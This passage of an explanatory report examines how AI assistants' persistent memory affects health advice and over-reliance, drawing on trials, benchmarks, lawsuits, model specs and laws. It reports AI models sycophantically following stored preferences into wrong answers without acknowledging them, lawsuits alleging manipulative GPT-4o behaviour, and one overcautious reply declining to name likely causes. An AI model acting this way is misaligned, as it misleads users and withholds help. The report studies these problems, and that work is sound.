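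When a stored preference influences a model's answer, the answer often doesn't mention it. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), the second Writer study behind the June report, tested eight models on financial questions along with invented user preferences that pointed to wrong answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% when the preferences were in the prompt. Depending on the model, between 52% and 85% of the wrong answers didn't acknowledge the preference. Checking the stored memories may not solve this, because the list or summary a user sees can be incomplete.

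The bad note can then influence more conversations. A question about poor concentration or a missed workout may be close enough in meaning for the system to retrieve the amitriptyline note again. If the woman repeats the assistant's explanation in a later chat, the system could save it as something she reported, and the original mistake would seem to have a second source. None of these studies followed a memory long enough to show how often that happens.

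### What the benchmarks leave out

The average effect of memory on accuracy depends on how often notes help as well as how much they help:

change in accuracy = (share of questions where notes help × gain) − (share where they mislead × loss).

Suppose memory raises accuracy by 10 points on 10% of questions and lowers it by 39 points on another 2%. The 39-point drop is what Mem0 caused for GPT-5.2 on moral questions. Overall, memory would add 1 point and take away about 0.8, for a slight gain. If it misled on 3% of questions instead, the result would be a slight loss. The benchmarks provide estimates of the gains and losses, but researchers choose the questions, so it is unknown how often memory helps or misleads in ordinary use. Some errors also matter more than others, and one missed allergy could do more harm than many unwanted references to cooking.

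Most of these tests use invented users, and none of the experiments that switched memory on and off used the memory built into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Jain and colleagues say they couldn't test commercial memory features directly because companies don't make them available to outside developers' programs. The tests also typically score a single reply, whereas a real user can object, ask a follow-up question or mention that she has stopped taking a medication.

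The benchmarks' main limitation is that they don't measure whether real users notice the worse advice or follow it. The trials of human reliance don't show this either, because they used the same advice with and without memory. Jain and colleagues showed the students in their study pairs of political explanations, one written with the student's own conversations as context and one without. About half the time, the students rated the two differently on how well they matched their own views. But they saw both versions side by side, unlike people using an assistant at home.

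## What changes when the advice is about health?

Health advice is much harder to check than the paperclip suggestions in the Google DeepMind trial, and mistakes in it can do more harm. Many people still ask an assistant before they ask a professional. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

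In the main trial of AI health advice, most people said they had followed the advice, and slightly more said so when the assistant had personal details about them. No known trial has tested whether people are more likely to follow bad health advice from an assistant that remembers them, so the evidence on memory and over-reliance in health is indirect.

### Three in four people say they followed the advice

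In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily follow a chatbot's advice even in casual conversation.

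The trial gave GPT-4o personal information about half of the people discussing a problem: their demographic details, their answers to well-being questionnaires and their answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% (95% interval for the increase: about 0.2 to 8 percentage points). Extra safety instructions and more actionable advice made no clear difference.

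The personalisation here came from information people had typed in just before the conversation, not from persistent memory. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger with real assistants, which may draw on hundreds of conversations. That is plausible, but a long history also contains more outdated notes, and people who notice them could trust the advice less.

The increase also isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the additional advice that people followed was probably acceptable and may have suited them better. A second model checked every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that the checker flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

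Participants were most likely to follow advice about health (73.0%), compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so they presumably come from a different grouping of the participants, and the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But people should follow some high-stakes advice, such as advice to see a doctor about a serious symptom.

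Following the advice didn't leave people better off than talking about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same.

All the figures for following advice are self-reported, and people may say they followed advice when they didn't. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. Giving to charity is very different from treating a headache, but the result is a reason not to assume that what people say about advice shows what they do.

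### Good models, poor results

A model can do well on a medical case and still be little help to the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a web search.

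| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition compared with people using AI assistants, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

Much of the loss happened in conversation. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message in 16 of them left out necessary information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. They had little to help them choose, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

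Persistent memory might supply some details missing from a first message, such as a long-term illness or a regular medicine, but it can't supply today's symptoms. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache from bleeding around the brain. Two participants described it in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

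Doctors fill such gaps by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched their final diagnosis.

### Can people tell when a medical answer is wrong?

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a much older model than today's, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. Four doctors judged the accuracy of the AI answers. In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

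| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because people found their hurried posts harder to understand. An answer could also count as "low accuracy" if three of the four doctors who reviewed it had marked it "maybe". Participants only imagined being the patient, so they had less reason to be careful.

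In another experiment, researchers showed 100 people AI answers and told each person, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted the accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label had no detectable effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. With so few people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on trust in the inaccurate answers. Labeling an answer as a doctor's is also a much more direct claim to the role than an assistant's remark about a user's headache last month.

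### Testing ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health can use a person's medical records. Soon after its launch, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and compared its 960 responses with the urgency levels that three physicians had chosen. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

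ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but it treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Someone who followed its advice would have sought care too late in about half of the emergencies, whether or not they saw the tool as their doctor.

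The test used written cases rather than people with months of chat history, so it doesn't show whether a stored history would have prevented these mistakes. OpenAI has since revised the product.

### AI that follows a patient over several visits

Researchers have tested AI with fuller medical memory, but under much more controlled conditions. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system for clinical conversations. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan from one visit to the next. It updates all three as it receives new information and checks the plan against clinical guidelines.

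The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases. Trained actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, over three text-based visits each time. Specialists who didn't know which was which judged AMIE's plans appropriate in 88% of first visits and the doctors' plans in 74%. At the second and third visits, there was no significant difference in overall appropriateness. AMIE's treatment recommendations were more precise at all three visits, for example in specifying doses.

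AMIE's lead over the doctors therefore didn't grow as the patient's history got longer. But the actual visits were only a day or two apart, even when the scenario set them weeks apart, so the doctors had little time to forget anything. Palepu and colleagues say this probably helped the doctors. They also say AMIE isn't ready for clinical care.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, later tested a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient had one chat with it before an urgent care appointment. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints. A physician watched every chat, ready to stop it if necessary, and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

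Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that no physician had to stop a chat with the chatbot, AMIE, on safety grounds. The physicians noted one made-up statement and corrected or added to as many as six chats. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Raters found its diagnoses similar in quality to the doctors' and its plans similarly safe, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could see AMIE's list before the appointment, which may partly explain the similarity in diagnoses.

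These results provide little evidence about consumer assistants, because a patient who got a wrong answer from AMIE had a physician on the same video call and an appointment within five days, and a person using ChatGPT at home may have neither. The AMIE studies also didn't compare the system with and without its memory.

### One headache over three conversations

A hypothetical case shows what memory can add to health advice. In January, a woman asks her assistant about a desk lamp and mentions that she has been getting headaches. The assistant suggests that they could be tension headaches. In March, she says she has started the combined contraceptive pill and asks what to do if she misses one. In May, she writes that her headaches are getting worse and that she sometimes sees zigzag lines before they start, and she asks which painkiller is best.

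Zigzag lines before a headache can be a sign of migraine with aura. Doctors generally advise people who have this against taking the combined pill, because the pill further raises their risk of stroke. An assistant whose notes show she takes the combined pill can make the connection and tell her to contact her prescriber promptly. Without memory, it might just compare ibuprofen and paracetamol, unless it asks what else she takes.

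Dates matter in this case. *PIA* (2026) describes a memory system for a consumer health assistant that stores the user's own words, along with when something happened and when the user mentioned it. If the woman says in March that she began the pill in February, the system can keep both dates and then check whether the zigzag lines started before or after she began taking it.

Suppose instead that she had asked her pharmacist about missed pills in March. The assistant would have no note of it and couldn't warn her. Memory could also make things worse. If she told the assistant in January that she took no regular medicines, it might rely on that note in May and not ask again, whereas an assistant without memory would have more reason to ask.

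There may also be something important that she hasn't told anyone. If she has been taking codeine most days, it could be making her headaches more frequent, but she might not mention it because she doesn't think of it as a cause. An assistant can easily treat a fact as false just because its memory has no note of it. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, tells the model that it can accurately memorise "the patient's complete medical history", but a consumer assistant can't count on having a complete history.

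The remaining danger is the guess from January. Suppose that at that point there was an 80% chance of tension headaches and a 20% chance of migraine, and that zigzag lines are 20 times as likely with migraine. These numbers are invented. The odds of migraine in May are then

(0.20 / 0.80) × 20 = 5 to 1,

or about 83%. But suppose the system saved the guess as "has tension headaches", and in May the assistant treats that as 99% certain. The odds become

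(0.01 / 0.99) × 20 ≈ 0.2 to 1,

or about 17%. The assistant has the same new evidence but now favours the wrong explanation, and may suggest a better chair.

A language model doesn't necessarily calculate like this, but the example shows what is lost when a note records a possibility as a fact. AMIE's list of diagnoses would keep migraine as an alternative. Storing her original words, as *PIA* does, would show that she had only mentioned headaches and that the assistant had added the explanation. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a system with separate rules for lasting facts about a person and for single episodes, so one headache need not be recorded as a permanent trait.

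If the woman tells her doctor that she gets tension headaches, as the assistant guessed, the doctor may write that down. Once she connects her medical records to the assistant, it will find its own guess there, and a professional will appear to have confirmed it.

### People without a regular doctor

A family doctor who knows the woman would probably ask about her medicines. Many people have no such doctor, and without an assistant they may search the web, see a different doctor each time or consult nobody.

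In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 25 patients in China, where the family doctor system is still developing and hospital appointments often last only a few minutes. For four weeks, the patients kept diaries about their use of assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. One asked about an inflamed ear, learned it could be serious and went straight to hospital. Eighteen said an assistant had helped them describe their symptoms accurately to a doctor. Others used an assistant to work out how to take a prescribed medicine or whether they needed another appointment.

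Some patients used the assistant to track their condition over time, which is part of a regular clinician's job. One with kidney stones said that doctors "won't constantly track your condition" and called the assistant her "health assistant". But she also compared it to an old friend, and another patient contrasted it with "a condescending doctor". They valued the assistant partly because it didn't seem like the doctors they knew. Most patients trusted clinicians more than the assistant for diagnosis and treatment.

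Memory would help an assistant track a patient's health over time. One patient complained that her assistant couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted itself. A dated list of symptoms and medicines could be especially useful to someone who has to explain everything to a new doctor at each visit. Palepu and colleagues suggest that systems like AMIE might one day provide continuity in fragmented health systems.

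The same independence carries risks. A patient with a uterine condition resisted a doctor's request to schedule surgery that day because she wanted to discuss it with her family and the assistant first. The study doesn't include the medical details needed to judge whether the delay was wise.

The study probably overstates how much people would naturally use an assistant. Cao and colleagues showed participants which assistants were available and paid them $1.50 for each diary entry, but nothing for days when they consulted neither an assistant nor a clinician. Most participants were young women with university degrees. The study also didn't compare participants' health with that of similar patients who had no assistant, so the benefits are self-reported.

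### Mental health

In therapy, the relationship is part of the treatment, so a bond with an assistant could help as well as harm. In a 2021 study by Woebot Health, about 36,000 users of its therapy chatbot, Woebot, rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in earlier studies had rated theirs with human therapists. The questionnaire covered, for example, whether users felt that Woebot cared about them. In a 2025 trial, users of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, also reported a bond comparable to that with human therapists. After four weeks, they had fewer symptoms of depression than people on a waiting list.

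Woebot's users gave their ratings within about five days, so the bond didn't depend on a long shared history. People who disliked the chatbot had probably stopped using it by then, which would raise the average. Neither study compared the same chatbot with and without memory, so they don't show whether being remembered strengthens the bond. Safety tests often leave memory out too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, covers replies to single messages, whereas dependence would develop over many conversations.

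Lawsuits against OpenAI name memory as a cause of harm. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, as Fortune (2025) reported. The complaints allege that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. According to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*, all seven plaintiffs claim that memory allowed ChatGPT to recall users' emotional vulnerabilities and tailor its responses to them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that one plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had no mental illness before ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis.

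OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

In a lawsuit from May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose allege that ChatGPT had become a trusted source of dangerous guidance about drugs. They say in their complaint that its answers built on earlier conversations (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*). According to PPC Land, persistent memory comes first among the five design features they blame. If the allegation is true, the assistant became more accommodating because of a stored history of drug use that should have made it more cautious.

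The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, made the allegation closest to the idea of an assistant as a clinician. They alleged in their complaint that ChatGPT had moved into "the role of confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its court reply, OpenAI denied causing his death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

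Lawsuits can reveal internal documents and complete chat histories, which surveys and short trials can't. But the plaintiffs in these cases blame flattery and humanlike behaviour as well as memory, and the cases involve people who were severely harmed, so they can't show how much memory contributed or how often such harm occurs.

The Raine complaint also suggests how a stored history could protect people. It alleges that OpenAI had documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could have stopped the dangerous ones, directed him to help or had a person review them. Several weeks of messages might reveal that someone is getting worse even if a single message doesn't.

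## What can developers and lawmakers do about over-reliance linked to memory?

Companies can change what an assistant stores, what it shows the user and how it talks about what it remembers. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with what it may call itself. No known trial has tested whether any of these remedies makes people less likely to follow bad advice. The case for each depends on which step it affects as users go from feeling known, to seeing the assistant in a particular role, to trusting it, to relying on it. Some remedies affect none of these steps and only improve the advice, but that still gives users fewer mistakes to follow.

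### Seeing, editing and avoiding memories

A page where users can read and correct stored memories mainly improves the advice. If the woman with the headaches finds "has migraines" on the list and deletes it, later answers needn't start from that mistake. The page might also lower trust, the third link, because users can see that the assistant has thirty short notes and not a medical history.

Some users want this kind of control. Of the eight people interviewed specifically about memory for *Before Bringing It Up*, three talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what a companion had stored. But this doesn't show that people use such controls, or that they judge advice better when they do. Reviewing stored memories also takes time, and the page that lists them may be incomplete, as OpenAI says of its own summary.

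What goes into the list also matters. In 2025, Willison was reassured to learn that ChatGPT's history of recent conversations included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. That design would keep out an assistant's guess that headaches come from stress, but it would also keep out the assistant's corrections. Bensal and colleagues found that notes without corrections caused much of the loss in accuracy.

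A temporary chat, which neither reads memories nor adds to them, acts on the first link. It also prevents a stored profile from influencing the answer, including through the extra sycophancy that profiles caused in some models. Willison values starting without stored memories when he works on code. The drawback is that the assistant won't know about a penicillin allergy unless the user mentions it again.

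Temporary chats can't undo any effects of repeated use, but a user can ask the assistant the same question with and without memory and compare the answers. A difference may show how memory affected the answer, although answers also vary by chance. Matching answers are only weak reassurance, because the same model wrote both.

Storing health information separately mostly protects privacy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A user has told the model that she is pregnant, and an email it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. Separate storage could keep her pregnancy out of the prompt, whereas the Spec relies on the model not to mention it.

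Keeping memories in separate spaces probably does little to reduce over-reliance, because the assistant still uses the health notes when it gives health advice. A space labelled "Health" that holds a person's medical records could make the assistant seem more like a doctor, though nobody has tested this. Separation also stops the assistant from using the health notes when a health question comes up in an ordinary chat.

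### Expiry dates

Expiry dates improve an assistant's advice by removing old notes from its memory. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough for an assistant to remember a passing mood. Another complained that an AI companion kept bringing up a cold from weeks earlier.

*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six ways for an AI agent to forget, including dropping the oldest items, dropping those unused the longest, and merging related items into summaries. Across 300 simulated runs, a hybrid of several methods scored best on a combined measure of coherence, task completion, social recall, privacy and cost. The simulations involved no real users and don't show which method gives safer health advice. Alqithami also argues against purely time-based rules because they discard old information that still matters.

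Suppose 10% of people taking a drug stop each month. The chance that a note saying someone takes it is still true after n months is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six months. If only 0.1% of allergy notes become wrong each month, the chance that an allergy note is still true is 0.999ⁿ, or over 99% after six months. A 90-day limit would delete both notes, even though the allergy note is almost certainly still true.

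It would be better for the assistant to ask the user whether an old note is still correct. If asking causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and acting on an outdated note causes 20 units of harm, the assistant should ask once the chance that the note is wrong exceeds 1 in 20. With these invented numbers, it should ask about the drug after a month and about the allergy after a little over four years.

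Companies can also make systems better at detecting when something they remember has ended. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the new memory design raised ChatGPT's score for staying accurate over time from 52.2% to 75.1% in OpenAI's internal tests. Despite this large improvement, errors are still common enough that a discontinued drug could stay on the list.

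### When should an assistant bring up a memory?

*Before Bringing It Up*, from October 2026, sets out detailed rules for using memories. Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters in two rounds, the second about memory. One participant was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the participant had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and was told to avoid anything cold because of an old preference.

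The researchers turned these complaints into a prompt called Reconsider, which tells a model to check each stored item before using it:

1. Whose information is it, and is it still true?
2. Has the user allowed this use?
3. Would the reply be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to use it now?
5. Does it support the conclusion the model wants to draw?

The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. If the woman with the headaches asks for a birthday message for her sister, the headaches fail the third check and the model leaves them out. If she asks about painkillers, the headaches pass that check, but the model must still check that she still has them.

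To test the Reconsider prompt, five models answered 80 invented scenarios, once with the prompt and once with brief instructions. Two other models compared each pair of answers without being told which instructions had been used. GPT-6 Pro rated the Reconsider answer better in 36.5% of pairs and the other answer better in 21.3%. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. The rest were ties. The benefit was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini, while the results for GPT and Claude were inconclusive.

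The memory rules seem to explain only part of Reconsider's lead. Reconsider also contains general advice about conversation, so the researchers ran another test with DeepSeek and Claude in which both versions had that advice. Reconsider's average lead for these two models fell from about 20 percentage points with either judge to 5.6 with one and 7.5 with the other. When both judges picked a side, they disagreed in about a third of cases, and no people rated the replies.

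Too much restraint can make an assistant less useful. In one scenario, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the stored history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the other reply, which named both possibilities.

The interviews also suggest that what people enjoy conflicts with what would let them catch a mistake. Participants generally liked a companion to continue a shared activity naturally, without announcing that it remembered. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the latest Model Spec as telling the model to work context in silently or naturally when possible. But KIberblick reports that under the Spec the model should also disclose an assumption or ask about it when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an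 action would be costly. Advice about medicines will often meet at least one of these conditions.

In a hypothetical case, a man tells his assistant in February that he takes no regular medicines. In August his doctor prescribes apixaban, a blood thinner, and he doesn't mention it to the assistant. In November he asks what he can take for a sore back.

| Use of the February note | Reply |
|---|---|
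| Silent | "Ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for a few days. Take it with food, and keep moving as much as you can." |
| Open | "In February you told me you take no regular medicines. Is that still true? If so, ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for a few days. Take it with food, and keep moving as much as you can. If you've started any medicine since, especially a blood thinner, ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen." |

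Taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding. The silent reply looks like ordinary advice, so he can't tell that it depends on a nine-month-old note. The open reply is 32 words longer and includes a question, but it gives him a reason not to follow the advice. It affects the fourth link, reliance.

It could also strengthen the first link, because a reminder of what he said in February may make him feel known. Researchers could test which effect matters more by planting an outdated note in the assistant's memory and counting how many people follow the resulting advice with each kind of reply.

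### Using a history without posing as a clinician

An assistant can address the second link, perceived role, by stating what information it lacks. When the woman asks about her headaches, it could tell her that it has no blood pressure reading, that as far as it knows nobody has examined her eyes, and that it knows only what she has typed since January. This tells her more than "I'm not a doctor", which applies equally to any medical question.

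There is little evidence that general labels and cautions help. Extra safety instructions made no clear difference in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, and Shekar and colleagues found that labels had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate answers. Neither study tested a specific statement of what the assistant didn't know.

The assistant should also refer people to someone who can examine them, and say who and how soon. For the man with back pain, that might mean asking a pharmacist about the ibuprofen, but getting emergency care if he has numbness around the groin or suddenly can't pass urine. If an assistant recommends a doctor for everything, people will waste appointments or learn to ignore the advice. The advice is also less useful to someone who can't get an appointment.

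Memory is probably most useful in preparing for that visit, because a professional can then check what the assistant has recorded. Most of the patients Cao and colleagues followed said an assistant had helped them describe their symptoms. For the woman whose headaches came with zigzag lines, the notes might read:

- First mentioned headaches in January. Reported in May that they were getting worse.
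- Reported in May that she sometimes sees zigzag lines before they start.
- Says she has taken the combined contraceptive pill since February.
- Not known: blood pressure, other medicines, family history.
- The assistant suggested tension headaches in January. No clinician has confirmed this.

The last line helps keep the assistant's guess from entering her medical record as a diagnosis. But she shouldn't have to wait for an appointment to hear about the risk from the pill. The assistant should tell her to contact her prescriber promptly and give her the notes to take along.

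### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's latest Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, has a new section on using context, including memories. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in KIberblick). Under the Spec, a model should also distinguish what users said from what it inferred, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For example, a model following this rule would not turn "has been getting headaches" into "has tension headaches".

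The same report says that the model should encourage contact with other people when this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for human relationships. On professional roles, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that the Spec's value of care includes "following relevant social and professional norms". A model can follow a doctor's norms, such as asking about other medicines, without claiming to be a doctor. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

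Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) compares Claude to a person with "good personal values while also being extremely good at their job". It suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a human. Its standard for dependence is whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it, for example, while helping them find support elsewhere. This standard allows a good deal of reliance, and it depends on Claude correctly judging what a person would endorse.

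OpenAI also tests models for "emotional reliance", which Search Engine Journal describes as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added it to the company's standard safety tests for new models. Search Engine Journal reports that an October 2025 update cut undesirable responses by 65–80% in OpenAI's own evaluations. These tests don't cover whether people follow wrong advice.

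An assistant's manner, which the company sets, may affect the role users see in it more than its memory does, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In the post *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI says it aims for a default personality that is warm but doesn't seek emotional bonds with users. If companies reduced that warmth further, users who like a warm assistant would lose something they value.

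Published guidance shows what companies intend, but their models don't always follow it. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' specifications, says it is unclear how consistently they comply. In one of its examples, GPT-4.1 broke a guideline on being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. Similar guarantees could mislead someone asking whether a treatment will work.

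### What the law covers

Lawmakers have focused on the professional role people see in AI assistants. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. It covers both advertising and the system's own output, and state licensing boards can enforce it. The law presumably bars an assistant from calling itself "Dr", but it probably allows the assistant to ask a user how her headaches have been since March and then whether her vision is blurred. Yet such follow-up may be what makes an assistant with memory seem like a clinician.

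Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI to help keep records and session notes, so the law allows AI to remember a client when a licensed person is responsible for the care. How far the law applies to general assistants not advertised as therapy is less clear. A 2025 Nevada law bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental healthcare.

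California's SB 243, also in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

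New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, comes closest to addressing memory. Its definition of a companion includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction. The law requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, but it doesn't regulate what a companion may store or how it should use a memory.

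Newer rules also rely heavily on disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Washington state passed a companion-chatbot law in 2026 that takes effect in January 2027 and has stricter protections for minors. These notices correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but someone who knows her assistant is software can still trust it as she would her doctor.

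Data-protection law applies to memory more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, and Alqithami discusses this right as a reason to build forgetting into AI agents. The regulation also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. A user could invoke these rights to remove a false note about migraines, but only if they find it. None of the laws described here requires an assistant to date a health note, check that it is still true, or tell the user when it has influenced an answer.

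### What if adults want to be remembered?

Many people like being remembered, and forgetting causes problems. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* felt more immersed when a character remembered things without prompting. Others were annoyed when the assistant failed to use information they had supplied. Someone with several illnesses may have to retype the same list of medicines every week if the assistant forgets it.

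Training an assistant to give warnings can also backfire. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example. In its constitution, Anthropic raises the concern that a model trained to follow such a rule even when it doesn't help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

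This is a good objection to making all assistants forget, or to putting a warning on every answer. Trials so far haven't shown that memory increases over-reliance, so they give lawmakers little reason to override what adults choose. The objection is weaker against dating an assistant's notes and checking them, since someone who wants an assistant to remember their medicines presumably wants the list to be correct.

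The Model Spec has an example of how to respect both an earlier wish and a present choice. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, placing the order without comment and flatly refusing are both violations. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait before deciding. If the user still wants the cake, the model can order it.

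Asking "May I take your depression into account?" already brings up the depression. *Before Bringing It Up* suggests asking permission without revealing the stored detail, and keeping to any standing agreement with the user. For example, someone could let the assistant use food preferences silently but require it to check medicines every time. Most people could reasonably do without a warning about a favourite soup, since a mistake would at worst spoil a dinner.
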